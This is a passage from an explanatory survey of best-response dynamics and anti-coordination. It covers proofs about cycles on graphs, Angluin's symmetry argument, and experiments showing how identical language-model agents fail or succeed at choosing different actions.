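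These turn-taking games are short. With m actions, player 1's first response has the highest score among m − 1 random draws. Player 2 then changes its action only if one of about m − 2 new draws is higher, which happens with probability just below one half. At later responses, the current score is already the highest of a larger set of draws, so another change is even less likely.

The two games also rarely end at the same equilibrium, because there are many. A random game in which two players have the same payoffs has m²/(2m − 1) equilibria on average, or about 25 when m = 50.

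Three or more players usually reach an equilibrium in simulations, but no one has yet proved that they do so in general. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues sampled 1,000 three-player games with 50 actions per player at each level of payoff correlation, and found the same pattern with 100 actions and with four players. Play still usually reached an equilibrium when the players' payoffs were highly correlated but not identical.

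This does not contradict the results for graphs. The two-step limit on a graph requires each agent's payoff to be a sum of separate payoffs, one from each neighbour. In a random three-player game, a player's payoff depends on the combination of the other two players' actions and generally can't be split this way. The doubled-graph argument then fails, and play can visit many states before it repeats one.

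A rough calculation suggests why best-response play usually reaches an equilibrium before it repeats a state. A game with three players and 50 actions each has 125,000 states, of which about one in 148 is an equilibrium. If play moved to a random state every round, it would take about 148 rounds on average to reach an equilibrium, but over 400 to return to a state it had already visited. This gap widens as the number of actions grows, although real best-response play is not random. Identical agents on a graph behave very differently, because their payoffs give them the same reason to switch at the same time.

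Two-player games without shared payoffs can cycle even when players take turns. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, calculate how common such cycles are in games with n actions per player. The table gives their results for large n.

| Payoffs | Average number of equilibria | Longest cycle of single moves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | On the order of √n |
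| Symmetric, with interchangeable players | Almost 2 | On the order of √n |
| One player's gain is the other's loss | Almost 0 | On the order of √n |
| Identical for both players | About n/2 | None beyond equilibria |

These cycles also determine how simultaneous play repeats, because it consists of two turn-taking games. If one game ends in a cycle of four moves and the other in a cycle of six, the players repeat their joint actions every 12 rounds. The two-step limit therefore comes from the potential, and two players with conflicting interests can have longer cycles.

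The order of moves can matter in random games too, as Karelas and colleagues recount. Heinrich and colleagues showed that play in a fixed order rarely reaches an equilibrium in large random games, even if one exists. Amiet and colleagues proved that play in a random order usually reaches one as the number of players grows. On graphs with mutual influence, however, play reaches an equilibrium in any order.

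### One-way and unequal influence

Unequal influence can produce longer cycles with only two actions, even if every agent wants to differ from every neighbour. Suppose three agents sit in a ring, and each earns 2 for differing from the next agent and 1 for differing from the previous one. The next agent always matters more, so each agent plays the opposite of whatever the next one last played. Simultaneous play from (0,0,1) then follows the same six-round cycle as in a ring where influence runs only one way:

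(0,0,1) → (1,0,1) → (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (0,1,0) → (0,1,1) → (0,0,1).

In any one-way ring with an odd number n of agents, every agent plays the opposite of its starting action after n rounds, so play returns to its starting state within 2n rounds. Demongeot, Noual and Sené study such rings as components of biological regulation networks.

*On the Convergence Properties of the Hopfield Model* (1990) includes these results in a wider theory of networks of threshold units. Besides the two results for symmetric influence, it covers antisymmetric influence, where each unit's effect on another is equal and opposite to the other's effect on it. Units that update together then repeat a cycle of four steps, as in matching pennies. In a research report with the same title, Bruck proves that cycles can be exponentially long in the other cases.

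Unequal influence is sometimes harmless. Multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change its choices, so the original proofs still apply if rescaling agents this way can make every pair of neighbours influence each other equally. On a tree, this is always possible when both neighbours in each pair care about differing, because we can start with one agent, rescale its neighbours to match, and continue outwards.

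On a graph with loops, rescaling works only if the product of the weights around every loop is the same in both directions. In the ring of three, the product is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in one direction and 1 in the other, so no rescaling can make the influence equal.

One-way influence doesn't stop agents from settling either, as long as it never leads back to the agent where it started. Suppose the agents are in a list, and each watches all the agents before it and none after it. If they use fixed thresholds and don't count themselves, agent 1 always makes the same choice because it watches nobody. Agent 2 settles one round later, then agent 3, and all n agents settle within n rounds even if they revise simultaneously.

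## Why identical agents find it hard to choose differently

In the two-agent game, the agents keep alternating between A,A and B,B because they revise simultaneously and follow the same rule from the same starting point. The alternation ends if they take turns or if they differ from each other. For example, if one agent always keeps its action, the other switches and play settles after one round, even though both revise simultaneously.

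Simultaneous timing can also keep agents who are not alike from settling. In the line of four agents that starts at (0,1,0,0), agents 3 and 4 switch together forever, although agent 3 has two neighbours and agent 4 has only one. But these agents could settle by adopting a better rule, such as one under which agents with a single neighbour never switch. Play would then stop at (0,1,1,0) after one round.

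Identical agents have no such escape. As long as they move together, every deterministic rule they could share makes them choose the same action.

### Angluin's argument

Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, proved a result of this kind for networks of identical computers in which exactly one must declare itself the leader. Itai and Rodeh describe her argument for four computers in a ring in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Computers opposite each other are always in the same state. If one declares itself leader, the one opposite does too, so the group either ends up with two leaders or never finishes.

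The proof carries over to anti-coordination. Suppose the agents run the same deterministic program, start with the same memory and the same action, and read their inputs and act at the same moments. Suppose also that they hold equivalent positions, so that each neighbour of one agent has an equivalent counterpart among the neighbours of the other. Aspnes, in *Leader election*, proves by induction that such agents stay alike:

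1. Before the first round, equivalent agents have the same memory and the same action.
2. Suppose this is still true after some number of rounds. Equivalent agents then see the same thing in the next round, because their neighbours are equivalent too.
3. A deterministic program always turns the same memory and input into the same output. Equivalent agents therefore choose the same action and store the same new memory, so the statement is true one round later as well, and so on forever.

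The proof holds however much memory or reasoning ability the agents have. An agent may store the whole history, notice that it has collided twenty times in a row, and work out a response, but its copy will notice the same thing in the same round and work out the same response. The two agents that matched forever under fictitious play are an example.

Symmetry prevents anti-coordination only when it makes neighbours alike. In the square, opposite agents are alike in the state (0,1,0,1), but there are no conflicts, so a group that cannot choose a leader may still anti-coordinate. In (0,0,1,1), agents 1 and 2 mirror each other, as do agents 3 and 4. Each pair shares an edge, so no shared deterministic rule can remove the two conflicts. If every agent could also tell its left neighbour from its right one, each would have a different view of the state, and a shared rule could send them to (0,1,0,1).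 This would not help at (0,0,0,0), because all four views would still be the same.

### What can break the tie

Identical agents need some difference that affects their choices:

- They can toss coins, either to choose an action or to decide whether to sit out a round.
- They can have names or numbers, together with a rule such as "the lower number takes A".
- They can have roles, which are names with a task attached.
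- They can take turns, so that the second agent sees what the first one did.
- They can have different histories. If the agents once happened to choose differently, one remembers playing A and the other remembers playing B, and each can keep its action from then on.

Each of these lets a shared rule give the agents different actions, but only if the rule uses the difference.

Random choices can separate agents that have no names, but Aspnes points out that they cannot guarantee success by a fixed deadline, because the agents' coin flips might all match until then. Randomness can still be fast on average. In one of Itai and Rodeh's methods for choosing a leader among computers in a ring, the computers know the ring's size, and each of the *a* remaining contenders steps forward with probability 1/*a*. If several step forward, only they continue, and if none do, the same contenders try again.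 In a large ring, choosing a leader this way takes about 2.44 attempts on average.

Equivalent agents may move at the same moments even when the timing is irregular, so irregular timing cannot replace randomness. Itai and Rodeh therefore treat unpredictable delays separately, and give each computer its own source of random numbers.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) discusses Thomas Schelling's focal points, which are options that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. People who need to make the same choice can coordinate on a focal point even if all the options are formally equivalent. But a focal point doesn't help identical agents choose differently, because it gives them no way to tell which agent should take which option. If the same option stands out to both, they both choose it.

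### Separating timing from sameness in language models

Copies of a language model nearly meet the conditions of Angluin's argument, because they run the same program and often receive nearly the same prompt. When they fail to choose differently, the timing of their moves and their similarity may both contribute, so an experiment has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's test with forks, each group consisted of five copies of one model. When copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, acted simultaneously, 90% of the episodes ended in deadlock. When they took turns, none of 30 episodes did. Two changes to the prompt also prevented deadlock while the agents still acted simultaneously. One told even-numbered agents to grab the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to grab the left. The other told all agents to wait a turn or two at random before grabbing.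 With either change, none of 20 episodes ended in deadlock.

Taking turns also removed the deadlocks for GPT-5.2 (25% under simultaneous play) and Llama 4 Maverick (77%). It did not help Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to wait. Agents that picked legal actions at random deadlocked in 13% of simultaneous episodes, less often than any of the five language models, although the samples are too small to show a real difference from GPT-5.2. Identical agents can deadlock for a similar reason that they can cycle, though a deadlock is not a cycle.

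### Thirteen models in one-shot games

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in single-round games, so the agents could not learn from a collision. Each agent knew only that the others were running the same model, could not communicate with them, and answered with a probability for each of its actions. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option listed would not look like coordination.

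They scored the expected joint payoff on a scale from −1 for the worst outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which players may randomise. In the simple two-action game, a pair scores 0 if each player tosses a coin, +1 if they always choose different actions and −1 if they always choose the same one.

Anti-coordination was the hardest of the seven types of two-player game tested. Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored below −0.5. With two actions and the simple payoff, such a score would mean that the two copies chose the same action more than three quarters of the time. The same three models scored above 0 in games that reward players for making the same choice, where reasoning alike helps both copies. Larger open-weight models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

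Both frontier models in the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) and GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026), kept positive scores in anti-coordination games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types of game, including anti-coordination, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three.

If two identical players in the simple game each choose A independently with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than ½. Their average score is therefore at most 0, and the same limit applies with more actions. A score of 0.86 in the two-action game would mean differing 93% of the time, so something must have distinguished the two copies.

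The labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" are the obvious candidate for a tie-breaker, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the agents had them. The methods section describes the two copies as Players 1 and 2, but according to the discussion, the agents had no player index to break the tie. If the prompts included the labels, or if the payoff table showed one player as the row and the other as the column, then the frontier models succeeded by using a tie-breaker. The weaker models would have had the same tie-breaker and made little use of it.

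Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the open-weight models in congestion games, where two teams, with four to six agents between them, gain by spreading out. They left out the frontier models because of the cost. With two options, eight of the eleven models scored below 0. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best, at about 0.5, but both fell slightly below 0 with three options.

### Labels, predictions and a shared plan

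In DivvyBench, Yuan and colleagues' test, agents can try again after a collision. Two agents have ten steps to take all eight targets in a scene, such as coloured balls on a table. They choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. In the dividing task, an agent gets a target only if the other agent chooses something else. In the matching task, both must choose the same target to get it. A third task mixes the two kinds of target. Most experiments used two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from February 2026, with its thinking mode turned off.

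Yuan and colleagues first set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0. With identical prompts, the agents never completed the dividing task. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help. Because the prompts now differed, Angluin's argument no longer applied, but the labels did not assign targets to either agent. Both agents kept choosing the same prominent target, and after each collision they revised their choices in the same way.

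In another method, each agent predicted the other's choice and responded to it. At a temperature of 0.7 and with the role labels, this raised success in the dividing task from 40.7% to 72.7%, even though only about 30% of the predictions were correct. Accuracy was low because the agents are similar. If both predict that the other will take the red ball, both take the blue one, so they collide and both predictions are wrong. The method still helps because wrong predictions can still send the agents to different targets. In the matching task, two agents who predict red both choose red, which makes their predictions correct, and accuracy was above 90%.

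In Theory of Scene, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, each agent works out how the whole team should divide the targets and then takes its own part. For example, if both agents put the targets in the same order, the leader and the follower can take different parts of the list. The table compares this method with prediction and with ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons about what it sees and then acts. Each single-task result comes from 150 episodes.

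| Method | Dividing | Matching | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predicting the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Deriving a division of work | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The prompt supplies much of the plan by instructing the agents to go through the targets in a common order and, where they must divide the targets, to take a share according to their role. Agents without such instructions may not arrive at a common rule. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that frontier models failed to coordinate even in minimal environments. According to Yuan and colleagues, telling those agents that their partner was an identical copy did not lead them to settle on a convention.

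A further experiment kept the Theory of Scene instructions and changed only the labels. The table gives success in the dividing task.

| Temperature | No label | A number | A role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 92.7% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 | 11.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Even with good instructions, agents without labels nearly always failed. Once they had different labels, their similarity helped, because both copies tended to derive the same plan. At temperature 0, the agents without labels were still not perfect copies, since they took at least one target in about a fifth of their steps, which exact copies could never do. Small numerical differences in how the model ran probably changed some close choices.

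How well agents use a bare label depends on the model. With ReAct and the role labels, the success rate in the dividing task was between 41% and 49% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-26B, but 93% for GPT-OSS-20B. Deriving a division of work raised success to at least 98% for all four models.

Using two different models does not guarantee different choices. When Yuan and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with Gemma-4-26B, ReAct's success in the dividing task rose only from 41% to 53%. Showing one of two Qwen agents the list of targets in reverse order raised success to 95%, because each agent tended to start from the top of its own list. The same change reduced success in the matching task from 97% to zero.

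### The limit for agents who share a distribution

Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on how often agents can choose different targets in one step if they draw independently from the same probability distribution. With two agents and K targets, let p₁, …, p_K be the probabilities of the targets. The agents collide with probability

p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K².

If two agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they pick the same target is the sum of the squared probabilities. This sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, where it is 1/K. The agents therefore choose differently with probability at most 1 − 1/K, which is 7/8 for eight targets.

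Equal probabilities are also best for N agents. The second agent avoids the first one's target with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier targets with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. The chance that all N agents differ is therefore at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

The chance that all agents choose different targets is at most about 21% for five agents and eight targets, and about 1 in 880,000 for 16 agents and 16 tasks. These limits hold for any model and any temperature, provided that the agents share one distribution. Once the agents have taken different targets, their histories differ, and they could use that difference to choose differently again.

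Labels help identical agents choose differently only to the extent that they change the agents' probabilities. Two agents are certain to differ only if there is no target that both might choose. Yuan and colleagues measured the distance between the two agents' distributions in the first step of the dividing task, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no target in common). With the same role labels, the distance was 0.31 under ReAct and 0.78 when the agents derived a division of work.

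### Whether sampling noise is enough

Language-model agents usually run at temperatures above 0, so one might object that sampling noise already breaks the tie. Yuan and colleagues reply that it does so unreliably. Their limit implies that agents who share a distribution have at most a 27% chance of finishing the dividing task in the minimum of four steps:

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

The factors fall because fewer targets remain after each step. But the agents have ten steps, so they can collide six times and still finish. In theory, two agents that chose uniformly at random among the remaining targets would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time, nearly as often as agents with labels and a plan.

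The language models' choices were far from uniform. If two agents have the same favourite target, and each chooses it with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven, they collide 81% of the time. Agents without labels could therefore fail in almost 90% of episodes at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, even though their outputs were random. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made no clear difference.

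Randomness also harms performance on tasks in which agents must match. Two agents choosing uniformly at random would complete DivvyBench's matching task only about once in 1,800 episodes. Yuan and colleagues found that higher temperatures lowered matching success for agents that predicted each other. Agents can avoid this harm by randomising only where they need to differ. With the Theory of Scene instructions, agents without labels completed every matching episode at all three temperatures, so the model could tell the two tasks apart, but it didn't spread its choices widely enough in the dividing task. A program could help by drawing a separate random number for each agent and putting it in that agent's prompt, where it would work like a label.

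*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) gives further evidence that noise helps to some extent. In its guessing game, groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents propose numbers that must add up to a hidden target, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all correct their guesses in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%.

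Riedl also gave the agents personas with invented names, occupations and personalities. These produced stable differences between the agents' guesses. But an agent cannot infer from its occupation whether to guess high or low, and in 600 runs with ten agents each, neither the personas nor an added instruction to think about the other agents significantly changed the success rate.

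## Do language-model agents best-respond to the last action?

The results on cycles and convergence apply to agents whose choices depend on what their neighbours just did. Two agents with a fixed habit of switching every round could also alternate together, so observing that pattern doesn't show that agents are responding to each other. Two best responders in an anti-coordination game stop alternating once they move one at a time, but agents that switch out of habit would continue, even at an equilibrium.

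### Perfect alternation in Snowdrift

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026. In each of 19,200 pairings, two copies of the same model played a game for ten rounds, choosing A or B simultaneously. After each round, each agent saw in its prompt what both had chosen and how many points it had earned. In half of the pairings, the agents also exchanged one-sentence messages before each move.

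The table gives the points an agent earned in each of the four games.

| Game | Both play A | It plays B, other plays A | It plays A, other plays B | Both play B | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | The opposite action |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | The same action |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Always B |
| Harmony | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Always A |

Snowdrift is an anti-coordination game. Two best responders who start on A,A would alternate between A,A and B,B, each earning 3 points one round and 0 the next, for an average of 1.5. They would each earn 3 every round if they stayed on A,A, but that is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 5 by switching to B.

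Without messages, Qwen's play looked like this cycle. In 583 of 600 Snowdrift pairings, both agents switched after every round, and 88.2% of those pairs were in phase. Granite did the same in 526 of 599 pairings, with 79.7% in phase. Qwen's average payoff was 1.70 points per round, close to the 1.5 of a perfect in-phase cycle.

### The same alternation where best response predicts none

The other three games show that Qwen and Granite were probably not best-responding. The table compares what simultaneous best responders would do with how often each model switched when it had no messages.

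| Game | Best responders would | Qwen | Granite | Gemma | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | Alternate if they start matched, otherwise stay | 99.5% | 98.5% | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| Stag Hunt | Alternate if they start unmatched, otherwise stay | 93.3% | 80.5% | 16.7% | 25.1% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Settle on B | 85.2% | 95.2% | 44.0% | 52.3% |
| Harmony | Settle on A | 99.8% | 92.7% | 13.4% | 27.9% |

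In Harmony, A earns more points than B whatever the other agent does, so no belief about the other agent's next move would make B a best response. Two agents who stay on A earn 5 points each in every round. Yet both Qwen agents switched after every round in 591 of 600 pairings, and Qwen averaged only 2.37 points.

The Snowdrift pairs that alternated out of phase, 69 for Qwen and 107 for Granite, were not best-responding to the last action. They started with one agent on A and the other on B, which is an equilibrium, so best responders would have stayed there. The agent on B was earning 5 and could expect 3 from moving to A, while the agent on A was earning 1 and could expect 0 from moving to B. Both agents still switched actions nine times in a row.

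These pairs may not be alternating to share the better role, even though doing so gives each agent an average of 3 points. In Harmony, 157 Qwen pairs also alternated out of phase, which gave each agent 2 points per round instead of 5.

Being in phase is not evidence of best response either. Two agents that always switch stay in phase if their first choices match and out of phase if they don't, so the share of pairs in phase depends only on how often the first choices matched. If each agent independently chose a particular letter first 94% of the time, about 88% of pairs would be in phase. Two copies of a model can easily agree that often on a first choice.

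Lorè and colleagues also rule out several other explanations. An agent that chose at random with fixed probabilities would switch at most half the time on average, and an agent that preferred one letter would stay on it. Two agents that copied each other's last action would never cycle in phase, because if they started on the same action, they would both keep repeating it.

Gemma and Falcon, by contrast, switched actions much more in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best response to A is B, than in Stag Hunt and Harmony, where it is A. The payoffs therefore seem to have influenced them, but they did not simply best-respond. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both played A at least 70% of the time, although B always gives a higher payoff. In Snowdrift, Gemma played A in 70% of rounds and switched 54% of the time, more than the 42% expected if it had chosen independently each round with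 that probability.

### Avoiding the last output

Lorè and colleagues suggest that a model may tend not to repeat its most recent output, which would produce alternation whatever the payoffs and whatever the other agent did. The format of the experiment may have encouraged this tendency. The agents had to answer with a single letter, so they had no room to reason before choosing, and without messages, each agent's side of the conversation was almost entirely a list of single letters.

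Testing this explanation would require changing how the prompt presents past rounds, for example by replacing the conversation with a summary so that the model's earlier answers no longer appear as its own output. Lorè and colleagues did not change how past rounds were presented, and they never swapped the letters or the order of the options.

Two other experiments would separate a habit from best response:

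- An agent could play Snowdrift against a program that always plays A. A best responder would move to B and stay there, while an agent that alternates out of habit would keep switching.
- The letters A and B could swap meanings every round. An agent that avoids its last letter would then repeat the same action every time. Two best responders in phase would keep changing actions, which would mean giving the same letter every time.

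The program would reveal any habit of switching, and the changing letters would show whether the habit is tied to the letter or to the action it stands for.

A further experiment by Lorè and colleagues shows that a model can alternate with high confidence. In Qwen agents exchanging messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they compared the model's internal activity after a cooperative message with its activity after a self-interested one. Then, whenever the model chose an action, they removed the component that distinguished the two. When they did this at layer 22 of 28, the switching rate rose from 6% to 70%. The model's average uncertainty was about that of a 97–3 choice between the letters, so it was not choosing at random. The result is consistent with the model alternating by default and messages normally suppressing this. But Lorè and colleagues did not try removing a random component for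 comparison, so other disturbances might have the same effect.

### What one-sentence messages changed

Messages made play much steadier. Across all models, games and framings, agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. The framings presented the game as a situation such as a business rivalry, a friendship or a negotiation between nations. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 showed a statistically clear fall in switching and 20 showed no clear change.

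Switching clearly rose in the other five:

- Falcon switched more in Snowdrift and Harmony when the prompt described the agents as friends.
- Gemma switched more in Stag Hunt and Harmony under the same framing.
- Gemma also switched more in Stag Hunt when the prompt described the agents as colleagues on a team.

Qwen and Granite account for most of the average drop in switching, because they switched most often without messages. In Snowdrift, messages cut Qwen's switching rate from 99.5% to 12.6%, but Falcon's only from 42.5% to 30.3%.

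With messages, Qwen's agents played more steadily, but they did not best-respond to each other's last action. They chose A in 92% of Snowdrift rounds and averaged 2.92 points, so they mostly stayed on A,A. They scored far more this way than they would have by alternating, but A,A is not an equilibrium, since either agent could have scored more by switching while the other stayed on A.

The prompt told agents not to reveal their intended actions in their messages. To test how the messages affected play, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with different text before the move and calculated how likely two successive choices were to differ. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this probability by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated statements, such as "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points, but when the prompt presented those statements as coming from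 the partner, the probability rose by 8.2 points. Qwen's choices therefore depended on both what the text said and who seemed to have written it.

Messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points in actual play, but the partner's latest message made almost no difference in the replays. The drop may instead come from the earlier messages, the different course of play or the act of writing a message. When an agent writes a message before choosing, its most recent output is a sentence, so a tendency to avoid repeating that output would no longer favour either letter.

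### Eighteen drivers and two routes

Larger groups allow a different test, because best responders who all see the same crowded option should all leave it at once. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, choose routes simultaneously for 40 rounds. In the simpler of two games, each driver took an upper or a lower route and lost 210 points plus 10 for every driver on that route, including itself. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone loses 300 points.

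Goodyear and colleagues note that this game has a potential function and conclude that best-response play converges. This holds when drivers revise their choices one at a time, but here all 18 chose at once. If 13 best responders start on the lower route and 5 on the upper, all 18 would choose the upper route next, pay 390 each, and then keep switching routes together.

Play sometimes came close to this. One sample prompt in the paper lists 5, 17 and then 4 drivers on the upper route in the first three rounds. Whether such swings lasted depended largely on how the prompt described past rounds, which Goodyear and colleagues varied in three ways:

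- The prompt contained either the full conversation, including the agent's earlier reasoning, or a condensed summary of all past rounds.
- It reported either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much more it could have earned on the best route.
- It showed either the agent's own past choices or also how many drivers had taken each route.

Summarizing the history had the clearest effect. When agents saw the full conversation, the less popular route carried only about 15% of drivers on average, compared with 50% in equilibrium. When they saw a summary, it carried about 40%. Agents with summaries also switched routes less and moved closer to an even split over the 40 rounds, while agents with full conversations showed no consistent progress.

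If every driver tossed a coin in each round, the less popular route would carry about 41% of them on average. The agents with summaries avoided the large swings, but they balanced the routes no better than coin tosses would. But they were not choosing at random. When the summary showed only an agent's own choices and regrets, agents switched far less often than two standard learning algorithms that Goodyear and colleagues ran for comparison.

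Agents also switched less when they saw only their own past choices, possibly because the route counts gave all 18 drivers the same signal, whereas their own records differed. Reporting regret did not consistently reduce switching in this game.

The agents explained their choices before making them, and Goodyear and colleagues give one example for each type of prompt. These examples suggest that the prompt changed the rule an agent followed:

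- With the full conversation, payoffs and route counts, an agent chose the route nobody had just used. This is a best response to the last round.
- With the full conversation but only its own choices and payoffs, an agent predicted that many drivers would leave the crowded upper route for the lower one. It then moved to the lower route itself, which made no sense if the prediction was right.
- With a summary of its own choices and regrets, an agent stayed on the lower route because its regret there had been consistently low.

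The last agent used its whole record, as in fictitious play, instead of responding only to the last round. Goodyear and colleagues observe that the full conversation often led agents to consider only the previous round. The agents' answers quoted here each come from the final round of a single run, so they illustrate types of reasoning but don't show how common each type was.

### A third route that is always cheapest

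The second game added a bridge between the upper and lower routes, so drivers could take the half of each that lost them fewer points. Taking the bridge always leaves a driver at least 30 points better off than taking either of the other routes, whatever the other drivers do. Like Harmony, this game has one action that a best responder would always choose. The table shows how many of the 18 drivers took the bridge on average.

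| Past rounds in the prompt | Feedback | Own choices only | Route counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Payoff | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Full conversation | Regret | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Summary | Payoff | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| Summary | Regret | 17.7 | 17.4 |

Agents that saw the full conversation, payoffs and route counts took the bridge least, even though they had the most information about the other drivers. One of them avoided the upper half of the network because it was crowded and favored the lower route because nobody had just used it. That would have been sensible in the two-route game, but here the empty route still gave a lower payoff than the bridge. The agent avoided crowds without comparing payoffs, so apparent best responses in the two-route game may also have been crowd avoidance.

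Showing agents their regret helped much more here than in the two-route game. An agent on the bridge saw a regret of zero every time, while an agent elsewhere saw that it could have done better. The prompt therefore already included part of the best-response calculation.

Agents given a summary and regret came closer to equilibrium than people had. In the 2009 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues on which this one was based, an average of 14.8 out of 18 people took the bridge. In equilibrium, all 18 drivers take the bridge and each loses 360 points, compared with 300 when they split evenly between the two original routes. This is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey worse.

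### Crowded bars and limited capacity

Models have also played versions of the El Farol bar problem, Brian Arthur's game about avoiding a crowded bar. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), 20 GPT-4o agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once it held 12 of them. All agents acted simultaneously at each of 1,000 steps, kept short memories and exchanged messages with nearby agents. In all ten runs, the number in the bar tended to settle slightly above 12.

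Although the agents acted simultaneously, they could hardly have all entered and left the bar together. They moved at most one square per step, and the bar was ten squares wide, so agents in different places needed different amounts of time to enter or leave. They also received different messages, and only those inside knew whether the bar was comfortable.

Agents inside the bar reacted to crowding: they chose to stay on their square 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues also found that agents outside stood still more often when the bar was crowded. Those agents could not see the crowding, but they may have been responding to messages or may have already joined a group waiting outside.

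The experiment can't show whether the agents best-responded, because the prompt gave them no payoffs or goal. Many stayed in a bar that the prompt described as uncomfortable, and their messages often expressed enthusiasm for the company, so they may have preferred being together to being comfortable.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used a version with explicit payoffs. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. Each agent saw the total demand in recent rounds, usually the last five to ten.

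The larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for the smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku). Mori and Johnson warn that other conditions also differed between the two groups, so model size may not explain the gap. Newer models have since replaced all six.

The baseline agents request at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. They exceed capacity in 25.9% of rounds when three agents share one unit, and in 31.25% when four share two. But this baseline is designed to protect the system, while the models were prompted to maximise their own payoffs. If all agents randomise so that none can gain by changing its own probability, each of three agents sharing one unit requests half the time, and together they exceed capacity in 50% of rounds. With four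 agents and two units, they do so in about 57%. The smaller models' 53.8% is therefore close to the rate for self-interested players who randomise in this way.

The overload rate also can't show whether agents were cycling. If all of them requested a unit in one round and none did in the next, they would exceed capacity in half the rounds. But they could exceed it in every round while playing an equilibrium. If two of three agents always request the single unit, each of the two loses a point per round. If one of them held back, demand would be within capacity and that agent would still lose a point, so neither gains by changing.

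Mori and Johnson argue that agents overload the system because they reason in similar ways about the same history. The personalities that the prompts gave some agents may also have contributed. For example, one prompt told the agent to expect that the bar wouldn't be too crowded, and an agent that follows this instruction will keep going to the bar after crowded rounds.

### A model that foresees the swap

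Some newer models can recognise the danger of simultaneous best response before play begins. The evidence comes from a matching game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Two agents each choose one of five levers in each of ten rounds, and they score a point whenever they choose the same one. Each agent sees the levers numbered in its own random order, so they can't coordinate by both choosing lever 1. The best response to the other agent's last choice is to copy it, but if both copy after a mismatch, they swap levers and still don't match.

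When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, to write a program for playing the game, it wrote that two agents who both follow "will keep swapping and never converge", and that exactly one should follow while the other stays. It proposed that each agent start on its own lever 1, then follow if the other agent's lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stay.

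The diagnosis was correct, but the rule does not work. If the two agents' first levers differ, each sees the other on a lever numbered above 1, so both follow and they swap. Each then sees the other on its own lever 1, which is a lower number, so both stay for the rest of the game. They match only if their first levers are the same. The probability of that is one fifth, so the expected score is 2 out of 10. In the experiment, the programs that Opus 4.5 wrote averaged 2.27 when each played against itself.

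Programs that Opus 4.5 wrote in separate runs did much better when paired with each other, with an average of 9.18. This is almost exactly what two agents would score if one follows and the other stays after the first round:

1/5 × 10 + 4/5 × 9 = 9.2.

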